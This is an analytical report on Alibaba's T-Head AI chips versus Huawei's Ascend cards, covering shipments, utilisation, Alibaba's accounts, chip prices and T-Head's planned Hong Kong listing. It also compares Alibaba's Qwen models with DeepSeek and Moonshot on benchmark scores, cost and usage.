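The number of customers is a poor measure of how much work the chips do. If 60% of the 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by May served 400 customers, the average customer used 840. That average would be the same if one customer used 100,000 chips and the others used about 590 each. So a rise from 400 to 650 customers could mean a large increase in use or almost none.

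Even the number of chips at a site is only an upper limit on how many are in use. For Huawei's building in Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of 100,000 cards by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, to get 76,000. The 92% figure for Shenzhen is the share reserved, and customers may leave reserved chips idle. Chips that are in use reach only part of their theoretical speed. If customers reserve 92% of a cluster, use those chips half the time and get 30% of their theoretical speed when they do, the cluster does about 14% of the work its specifications suggest.

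The figure of one half in that example is a guess. Wu's remarks about excess demand suggest that Alibaba's real figure is higher, since a company short of computing has good reason to keep its chips busy. But he was describing all of Alibaba's computing, including its Nvidia chips, and Alibaba could be short of Nvidia chips while its Zhenwu chips sat idle if customers found the Zhenwu chips harder to program. The hours that customers pay for on each type of chip would be much better evidence, and Alibaba's cloud must already record them for billing.

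## What the accounts, prices and share sale show

Huawei sells Ascend cards and complete systems, so it earns its money on delivery, and the buyer bears the risk that the chips will sit idle. T-Head supplies most of its chips to Alibaba's cloud, which keeps them and rents out their computing time for years. A Zhenwu chip earns rent and saves Alibaba the profit it would have paid an outside supplier. In March 2026 Alibaba's managers presented T-Head to analysts as a way to secure supply and control costs, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* (2026). T-Head also has some direct buyers, and The Bamboo Works' *T-Head is a chip maker* names the phone carrier China Unicom as one of them.

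The savings take years to show up in profits. Suppose T-Head can supply a card for 50,000 yuan that replaces an Ascend costing 80,000 (the first number is a guess, since Alibaba doesn't publish its costs). At T-Head's early 2026 pace of about 280,000 cards a year, Alibaba would save 8.4 billion yuan on each year's cards. But accountants spread a chip's cost over its working life. If that is five years, each year's cards would add only 1.7 billion yuan to annual profit. After three years, the gain would be about 5 billion yuan a year, or 2% of the cloud business's current revenue.

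### Alibaba's September-quarter accounts

Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.48 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Alibaba (2026) reported that its operations generated only 15.69 billion yuan of cash, leaving a free cash outflow of 34.47 billion yuan, which it attributed mainly to cloud infrastructure.

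The company held 487.9 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, enough to last about three years at the average outflow of the last two quarters. It also launched a $10 billion share placement in August to pay for data centres and computing equipment.

Higher spending does not always buy more computing. Alibaba's capital expenditure was even higher in the June quarter, at 67.68 billion yuan, and the company attributed this partly to rising prices for chip components. The totals also combine Zhenwu chips with bought accelerators, ordinary processors and buildings, so they don't show how much Alibaba spends on its own chips.

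The cloud business is becoming more profitable. Its revenue rose 53% to 60.97 billion yuan and its operating margin rose from 10% to 14.5%, giving a profit of 8.8 billion yuan, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026). Alibaba attributed the improvement to higher revenue and greater efficiency. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that revenue from AI-related products reached 17.92 billion yuan, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Some of that work ran on Nvidia's chips and some on Zhenwu, in unknown proportions.

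Part of the cloud division's profit may come from other parts of Alibaba. Only about 37 billion yuan of its revenue was recurring and came from outside customers. The other 24 billion must have come from Alibaba's own businesses, equipment sales and other one-off work. The division that develops Qwen and its app is probably one of the internal customers. It lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because of the cost of running the app. Together, the cloud and Qwen divisions lost 1.7 billion yuan.

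#### How little T-Head adds to reported revenue

These accounts don't list T-Head separately, because Alibaba began reporting it together with the cloud unit in the June quarter. The 2025 figures still allow an estimate of its direct sales. The cloud unit alone had revenue of 39.8 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025, according to eHangzhou's *Demand for AI services drives Q3 growth for Alibaba* (2025). The merged division's 53% growth implies that the cloud unit and T-Head together had almost exactly the same revenue in that quarter. Allowing for rounding, T-Head's sales to anyone other than the cloud unit were at most about 0.2 billion yuan, or some $30 million.

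Bernstein's estimate for T-Head is about $610 million for all of 2025, or roughly $150 million a quarter. Most of that must therefore be chips that went through Alibaba's cloud, either for its own data centres or for resale to customers as equipment. T-Head was a large supplier in 2025 but made almost no direct sales.

### T-Head's planned listing

Alibaba confirmed on 22 January 2026 that it planned to list T-Head separately, and Alibaba's New York shares rose 5% before trading opened, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026). In June T-Head raised its registered capital, the amount its owners formally commit to the company, from 300 million yuan to 1 billion. This was the first increase in more than three years, according to Cao (2026) in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*, an article in the Alibaba-owned South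 China Morning Post. The extra 700 million yuan is small for a chip company and would buy about 2,800 of Huawei's best cards at September's prices, so the increase was probably meant more to prepare for the listing than to pay for chips.

T-Head applied confidentially to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 11 September, and Alibaba disclosed the application on 10 November, CNA reported. The listing still needs regulatory approval. International Financing Review's sources expect it in 2027 and say T-Head aims to raise $2 billion to $3 billion, according to The Standard.

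Alibaba's filing describes the plan but gives no financial information about T-Head. Alibaba owns all of T-Head and expects to keep it as a subsidiary, IT之家 reports, but has not decided how many shares to sell or how large a stake to keep. *传考虑分拆平头哥 阿里目标180元* (郭, 2026), an investment column from January, cites market estimates that T-Head is worth $25 billion to $62 billion. At those values, raising $2 billion to $3 billion would require selling 3% to 12% of the company.

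Alibaba wants to list T-Head partly to make it look more independent to customers and suppliers. That might reassure cloud companies that don't want to buy from a rival. But Alibaba would still control T-Head and have first claim on its best chips.

In the filing, Alibaba expects the sale to score below 5% on every size test in the exchange's rules, which would make it too small to require fuller disclosure, according to 聯合新聞網. This figure doesn't show how large T-Head is, because the tests compare only the part being sold with the parent's revenue, profit, assets and other measures. If Alibaba gave up a tenth of T-Head, the unit could have almost half of the group's revenue and still stay below 5% on the revenue test.

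A prospectus would be far more useful. In its notice for an earlier spin-off, *Proposed Spin-Off and Separate Listing of Banma Network Technology Co., Ltd*, Alibaba describes a prospectus as containing financial statements and detailed information about the business and its managers. Hong Kong prospectuses normally include about three years of audited accounts, give the share of sales that goes to the five largest customers, and describe dealings with the parent company. A T-Head prospectus should therefore show how much T-Head sells to Alibaba's cloud and how the two set their prices. It may not reveal who makes the chips, since companies often identify a sensitive supplier only as "Supplier A".

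The listing may also never happen. Fortune (2023) reported that Alibaba cancelled a planned spin-off of its whole cloud business in November 2023 and blamed new US chip rules. T-Head is at least as exposed to such rules as the cloud business was.

### Huawei's revenue from AI chips

Huawei forecasts about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither figure is audited, because Huawei, which is not listed on any stock exchange, doesn't separate Ascend from its other equipment in its annual accounts.

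Huawei's $12 billion forecast looks low compared with estimates of its shipments. If Huawei ships 1.2 to 1.5 million cards in 2026, $12 billion works out to 54,000 to 67,000 yuan a card. The cheapest of its three main cards cost about 60,000 yuan in January and over 80,000 by September. Large customers may get discounts, and quoted prices in China often include a 13% sales tax that doesn't count as revenue. Huawei also made the forecast before most of this year's price increases, so it could well earn more than $12 billion without making more chips than it planned.

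Huawei's revenue is better evidence of demand than T-Head's customer count, because Huawei's customers buy the cards instead of renting them. But it is a less reliable measure of how much computing power Huawei supplies, because revenue rises when Huawei passes on higher memory costs, even if shipments don't.

### What the chips cost

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT. That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract, according to Reuters' sources in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Bloomberg's source put the rise at about 60% over three months, to around 250,000 yuan ($37,300), according to finanzen.net's *Huawei-Aktie* (2026).

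The two accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's figures imply a price of about 156,000 yuan in June, and Reuters' imply between 167,000 and 208,000 in July. A steady rise to 250,000 in September would fit both. Prices also vary with order size and extras such as networking. All of these prices were quotes for a card Huawei had not yet released.

The last column of the table divides September's price by the card's memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast it generates text.

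| Card | Price in January 2026, yuan | Price in September 2026, yuan | Yuan per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 | Over 110,000 | 34,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 | Over 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Not on sale | Over 250,000 | 63,000 |

The 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan more than the 950PR. The two use the same die and have the same peak speed, so nearly all of the difference must come from the memory and what buyers will pay for it. The 144 GB version of the 950DT would need six 24 GB stacks. A Shenzhen broker quoted $4,000 a unit for smuggled HBM3E, and six at that price would cost about 160,000 yuan. That is close to the price gap, though Huawei hasn't said what it pays for memory.

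Bloomberg reports that a 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, which is more than four times as fast at FP8 and has about twice the memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that could buy either would have little reason to choose the 950DT, apart from pressure from Beijing and the risk of losing access to Nvidia's chips. The high price is therefore a sign that buyers have few alternatives.

Zhenwu cards seem to have no public price. Bernstein's and IDC's estimates imply $2,300 a card, but that is not a market price. Without a price or a production cost, nobody outside the company can tell whether Zhenwu computing is cheaper than Ascend computing, or whether Alibaba rents it out at a loss.

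### Forecasts made during a share sale

On 19 November Wu told analysts that T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. He also expected cloud and AI profit margins to improve significantly by 2028, as Alibaba relied less on outside chips, according to Yicai Global.

The supply forecast could come true if T-Head makes far more chips or if Alibaba gets fewer from elsewhere. Alibaba applied to buy about 950,000 US accelerators, more than three times what T-Head ships in a year at its early 2026 pace. If Alibaba wants a million new chips a year, T-Head would have to make at least 800,000 of them to provide what most people would call a vast majority. But T-Head's share would also rise if Alibaba couldn't buy Nvidia's chips and made do with fewer. Wu's plan to buy more inference chips from other Chinese companies makes the forecast harder to meet, unless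 he was counting computing power instead of chips.

The margin forecast also depends on volume. In the example at the start of this section, three years of savings at T-Head's current pace raised the cloud margin by only about two percentage points. A significant improvement would require many more cards, larger savings per card, or higher prices for customers.

Wu's growth targets are more cautious than his remarks about chips. He kept the cloud business's growth target for the fiscal year starting in April 2027 at 30% to 45%, below the 53% Alibaba had just reported, and expected growth above 50% to return only in the second half of 2028. If he thought large numbers of V900s would arrive soon after the first quarter of 2027, a higher target would make sense. He may expect supply to stay tight for another year, or he may have picked a target Alibaba can easily beat.

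Wu also said that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment in AI infrastructure. Capital expenditure fell by a quarter between the June and September quarters, but Alibaba attributes such swings partly to the timing of purchases. The company also plans to expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, which is hard to do while spending less.

Alibaba has had a financial interest in good news about T-Head all year. The unit kept a low profile until 2026, as Cao notes, and Alibaba began to publicise its progress once the listing was planned. Eleven days after T-Head filed its listing application, which was not yet public, Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. He made his forecasts for 2027 and 2028 nine days after the application was disclosed and one day after Alibaba's shares hit a 22-month low.

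Some of these claims are more flattering than independent counts, though none of this makes them false. Caixin Global's January timeline lists T-Head's chip as the highest-shipping domestic GPU of 2025, but by IDC's count Huawei shipped three times as many cards as T-Head that year. The claim is true only if Ascend is not a GPU, and IDC appears to put T-Head's own chips in the non-GPU category as well.

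Alibaba's shipment totals also imply faster growth than IDC found. The company reported shipping 470,000 chips by February and later gave a total of 560,000, which Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026) dates to April. The increase works out to 30,000 to 45,000 chips a month, depending on the exact dates, while IDC's count for the first half of the year averages about 23,500. T-Head may have had two or three unusually good months, or Alibaba and IDC may count shipments differently.

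Investors can check some of Wu's promises sooner than others. They will know by the end of March 2027 whether the V900 is on sale, quite possibly before they decide whether to buy T-Head's shares. A missed date would hurt the listing, so Alibaba had good reason not to announce a date it expected to miss. The forecasts for 2028 carry much less risk for Alibaba, because T-Head should have sold its shares long before the results are known.

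## Whether Alibaba has caught DeepSeek on models

Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max, its best AI model at the time, at the 20 May 2026 summit where it launched the M890, according to Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Max* (2026). Reuters reported that month that Alibaba was competing with Huawei over chips and with DeepSeek over models. The two contests are connected because Alibaba sells both products through the same cloud. A good model attracts customers whose requests keep the chips busy, and more chips let Alibaba train and serve larger models.

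DeepSeek took the lead in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to the best American systems at a reportedly much lower cost. In June, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said R1 had made the company realise it was behind. Bloomberg's *Alibaba staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough* reported that Alibaba's engineering leaders cancelled the Chinese New Year holiday and told staff to sleep in the office. Tsai said Alibaba launched its own version, the Qwen series, within a few weeks. Qwen models had existed since 2023, so he presumably meant a new generation. Reuters later judged that DeepSeek's clear lead among Chinese models had lasted less than a year.

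### Two years of releases

The table lists the main releases since then. Most of DeepSeek's dates come from its release list (DeepSeek, 2025). A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. The number in brackets is how many parameters the model uses for each token.

| Date | Company | Model | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
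| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Open |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Up to 235 billion | Open |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Closed |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.2 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Open |
| January 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Not reported | Closed |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, preview | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Open |
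| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Flash, preview | 284 billion (13 billion) | Open |
| 20 May 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | Not reported | Closed |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Flash, update | 284 billion (13 billion) | Open |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (about 95 billion) | Open |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Open |
| 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, full release | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Open |
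| September 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, update | Not reported | Closed |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Not reported | Open |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, update | Not reported | Open |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | Closed |

DeepSeek lost momentum between R1 and V4. Qu writes in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that it kept delaying a major new model while Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and others released updates quickly. Since summer 2026, DeepSeek has released something almost every month, but mostly versions of Flash, its smaller model.

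Every DeepSeek model in the table is open. Alibaba usually releases its smaller models openly and keeps its largest closed, as The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* noted in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max was an exception. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks it among open-weight models, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the September update as proprietary. Qwen4-Max is also closed, though Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Alibaba will release smaller Qwen4 models as open weights.

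### Scores on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the most widely quoted independent score, the Intelligence Index. The current version combines nine tests, with office work, coding, science and general knowledge each making up a quarter of the score. In the main office test, a model has to produce finished documents from the files of a simulated business project. The general knowledge tests include 3,000 factual questions, and models lose points for guessing.

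The firm replaces tests often, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 in May and 47 in August, although the model had not changed. Each row of the table therefore shows scores from about the same time, and only scores in the same row are comparable. In the May row, the DeepSeek and Moonshot scores date from April.

| Date | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
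| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking: 40 | V3.2: 42 | Kimi K2.5: 47 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max: 56.6 | V4 Pro, preview: 52 | Kimi K2.6: 54 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max: 58 | V4 Pro, full release: 53 | Kimi K3: 60 |
| October–November 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, update: 34 | V4.1 Flash, update: 32 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |

Alibaba overtook DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's index in May 2026, about 16 months after R1's release. In January 2026 Alibaba's best model was still slightly behind DeepSeek's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) then recorded a ten-point gain for DeepSeek with V4 Pro. Less than a month later, Qwen3.7-Max passed V4 Pro and became the highest-ranked Chinese model, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

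The lead has since changed hands. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports a score of 50 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash update of 31 July, when Qwen3.7-Max stood at 46 or 47. Alibaba regained the lead within weeks with Qwen3.8-Max. By late October its lead was only two points, small enough that a different choice of tests could reverse it. That comparison predates Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba's lead may have grown again.

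#### A flagship against a small model

The last row of the table compares Alibaba's largest model with V4.1 Flash, which is from DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper line. The Qwen3.8-Max update cost $10.03 per task on the index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts Google's model at about $7.76 per task, roughly 13 times the cost of DeepSeek's, which implies about 60 cents for DeepSeek. Alibaba's model therefore scored two points higher at about 17 times the cost per task. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cut the cost of an average task by about 60%. If that held on the index, Qwen4-Max would still cost six or seven times as much as V4.1 Flash.

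Alibaba does better with very small models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August, one point below the full release of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the Qwen model "a truly astonishing model". At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 27 gigabytes and can run on one accelerator or a powerful desktop computer, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash needs 284 gigabytes.

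Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is a small model, but it cost more per task than DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, which uses a later version of the index, gives Qwen3.8-27B a score of 34 and a vision version of V4 Flash 35. V4 Flash without vision cost $0.22 a task, compared with $0.82 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the vision version wrote about four times as fast as Alibaba's model. One likely reason is that V4 Flash uses only 13 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.8-27B presumably uses all 27 billion.

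#### How far both are from the leaders

Both companies look weaker on the newest version of the index. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in August, but its September update scores 34, and DeepSeek scores 32. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 59, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 36.

Stronger American models came out in between, but the tests also changed. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that 60% of the weight now comes from private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on. With the change, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The earlier gap was probably small partly because models had been trained on public test questions or similar ones. The new version also has more long tasks for agents, so the gap could have grown partly because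 open-weight models are weaker at that kind of work.

### Tests of coding and office work, and blind votes

DeepSeek's best recent result is on FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the index. A model has to make 132 changes to real open-source programs. Software tests and an AI judge assess whether each change works and meets the standards of the program's maintainers. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. The October update of V4.1 Flash scored 28%, the best of any model with released weights and slightly above Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

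Alibaba leads DeepSeek on GDPval-AA, in which models carry out office tasks from economically important fields and AI judges compare the results in pairs. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,739 in August, while Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* gives DeepSeek's September model 1,632. The scores use the Elo system from chess, so a 107-point lead means the judges should prefer Alibaba's work about 65% of the time. Alibaba's model reaches its score by working much longer, taking 64 steps per task where Qwen3.7-Max took 14, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.

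Arena, a public website, measures which AI models people prefer. Visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into Elo scores. According to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the two companies were tied in coding in early October, with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 1,528 (±11) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 1,524 (±8).

Qwen4-Max broke the tie in one kind of coding. In the week of 16–22 November it scored 1,751 in front-end development, building the parts of a website or program that users see. The October update of V4.1 Flash scored 1,658, according to IT之家. A 93-point lead means voters should prefer Alibaba's result about 63% of the time. This is the best independent comparison of the two companies' newest models, but it covers a narrow skill. Voters can easily see whether a page looks good and works, but they are unlikely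 to notice code that will be hard to maintain, which FrontierCode is meant to detect.

Qwen3.8-Max came 26th on Arena's general ranking in the same week, with 1,484 points. IT之家's list of the Chinese models goes down to 30th place and doesn't include DeepSeek.

### What the companies report

Alibaba reported a coding score of 75.7 for Qwen4-Max, ahead of 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. These margins are small, and a developer chooses which tests to publish. The company also reported large gains on Work360, its own test covering 721 specialised fields. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, mentions one claim that outsiders can check, that the model placed sixth on Arena's coding ranking. A week later, IT之家 reported the model in ninth place for front-end development, behind three models that had just entered the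 list. If both refer to the same ranking, Alibaba's claim was accurate when made.

DeepSeek claimed in April that V4 Pro was the best open model available and published scores close to those of the leading American models. Artificial Analysis ranked it second among open models, behind Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek admitted that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. It claimed that the October update of V4.1 Flash scored better on tests, worked faster and gave shorter answers, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

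### Moonshot and the other competitors

Alibaba overtook DeepSeek but did not lead Chinese developers for long. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came within three points of the world's best model in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It beat Qwen3.8-Max in August and cost less per task. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 12 points ahead of the Qwen3.8-Max update and 14 ahead of V4.1 Flash on the newest index. Arena's voters, however, put Qwen4-Max 68 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro in front-end development.

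Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same index score as V4.1 Flash, and Xiaomi and Tencent also have models on Arena's lists. ByteDance is competing too, but its rapid releases are little evidence of quality. Alibaba's new model was already ahead of DeepSeek on the index when Reuters described Alibaba as chasing DeepSeek in May, and by July Moonshot was the leading Chinese company. Alibaba can also benefit from Moonshot's success because it is an investor in the company and supplies computing for Kimi K3.

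### How much people use the models

Reliable usage figures are scarcer than test scores. QNA's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) describes Qwen as one of the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models. Downloads are a weak measure of use, because one company's automated systems may download a model hundreds of times, while another company may serve a million people from a single copy. Download counts also exclude Alibaba's closed models, which nobody can download.

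Paid use is just as hard to compare. Alibaba's AI-related revenue covers much more than Qwen, and DeepSeek, a private company, publishes no accounts. Such accounts would leave out much of the use of its models anyway, because any cloud company can run them and keep the revenue. Alibaba can do this, since T-Head tuned its software for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

Low prices are DeepSeek's main attraction. The July version of V4 Flash cost 28 cents per million output tokens and performed close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). DeepSeek now charges about four times as much, $1.20, for V4.1 Flash, but that is still less than the $4.50 Alibaba charges for Qwen4-Max.

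Alibaba has the more valuable known partner. Tsai said in early 2025 that Alibaba would supply AI for Apple's iPhones, a deal that drew scrutiny from US officials. In November 2026, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026) reported an agreement to build Qwen into Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The agreement could bring Qwen very many users in China, though it would show more about Alibaba's reach and standing with regulators than about how Qwen compares with DeepSeek.

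### Whether owning the chips helps

A company that designs both chips and models can fit them to each other before either is finished. Its chip engineers can support the number formats the next model will use, and its model engineers can choose a size and shape that suit the chip, as Huawei's Pangu team did for Ascend. Alibaba plans to do something similar on a larger scale. Its V900 is meant to support Qwen models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware.

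Alibaba's own chips probably did little to help it overtake DeepSeek. Qwen3.7-Max passed V4 Pro on the day Alibaba launched the M890, and Eddie Wu did not say until November that Alibaba was training the next Qwen on its own chips. Alibaba must have caught up mainly with hardware that DeepSeek could also have used, although Alibaba had far more money to pay for it.

Alibaba's prices don't yet show that T-Head's chips have made computing cheaper. Qwen4-Max costs 25% less per token than Qwen3.8-Max, but it also uses 25% fewer parameters for each token, which is enough to explain the whole price cut. Alibaba might be keeping any savings from the chips as profit.

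DeepSeek gets some of the benefits of joint design without owning a chip company. It tested one of V4's main efficiency techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) reports that V4 also ran on Cambricon chips. DeepSeek can choose whichever supplier offers the best chip, whereas Alibaba would find it awkward to abandon T-Head if the V900 disappointed.

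The better argument for owning chips is supply. According to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*, DeepSeek said in April that a lack of computing power severely limited how many customers V4 Pro could serve. A company with its own chips can give its own models priority, as Wu has promised to do. But T-Head also has supply problems, and Wu says shortages are slowing Alibaba's expansion. Investor.bg also reported that DeepSeek was discussing its first outside funding with Tencent and Alibaba, so Alibaba could end up owning part of its rival.

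Alibaba has also lost researchers despite having its own chips. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work, left in early March 2026, the third top executive to go, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026). In January, Lin had said that Chinese companies were unlikely to catch their American rivals because they were "stretched thin just meeting delivery demands". Alibaba responded to his departure by promising more resources for its models.

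The departures have not visibly slowed Qwen. Qwen3.7-Max came out in May and may have been largely finished when Lin left, but Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, both of which scored well above their predecessors in independent tests. Earlier research by Lin's team may have helped with those models, so the departures could still weaken Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5.
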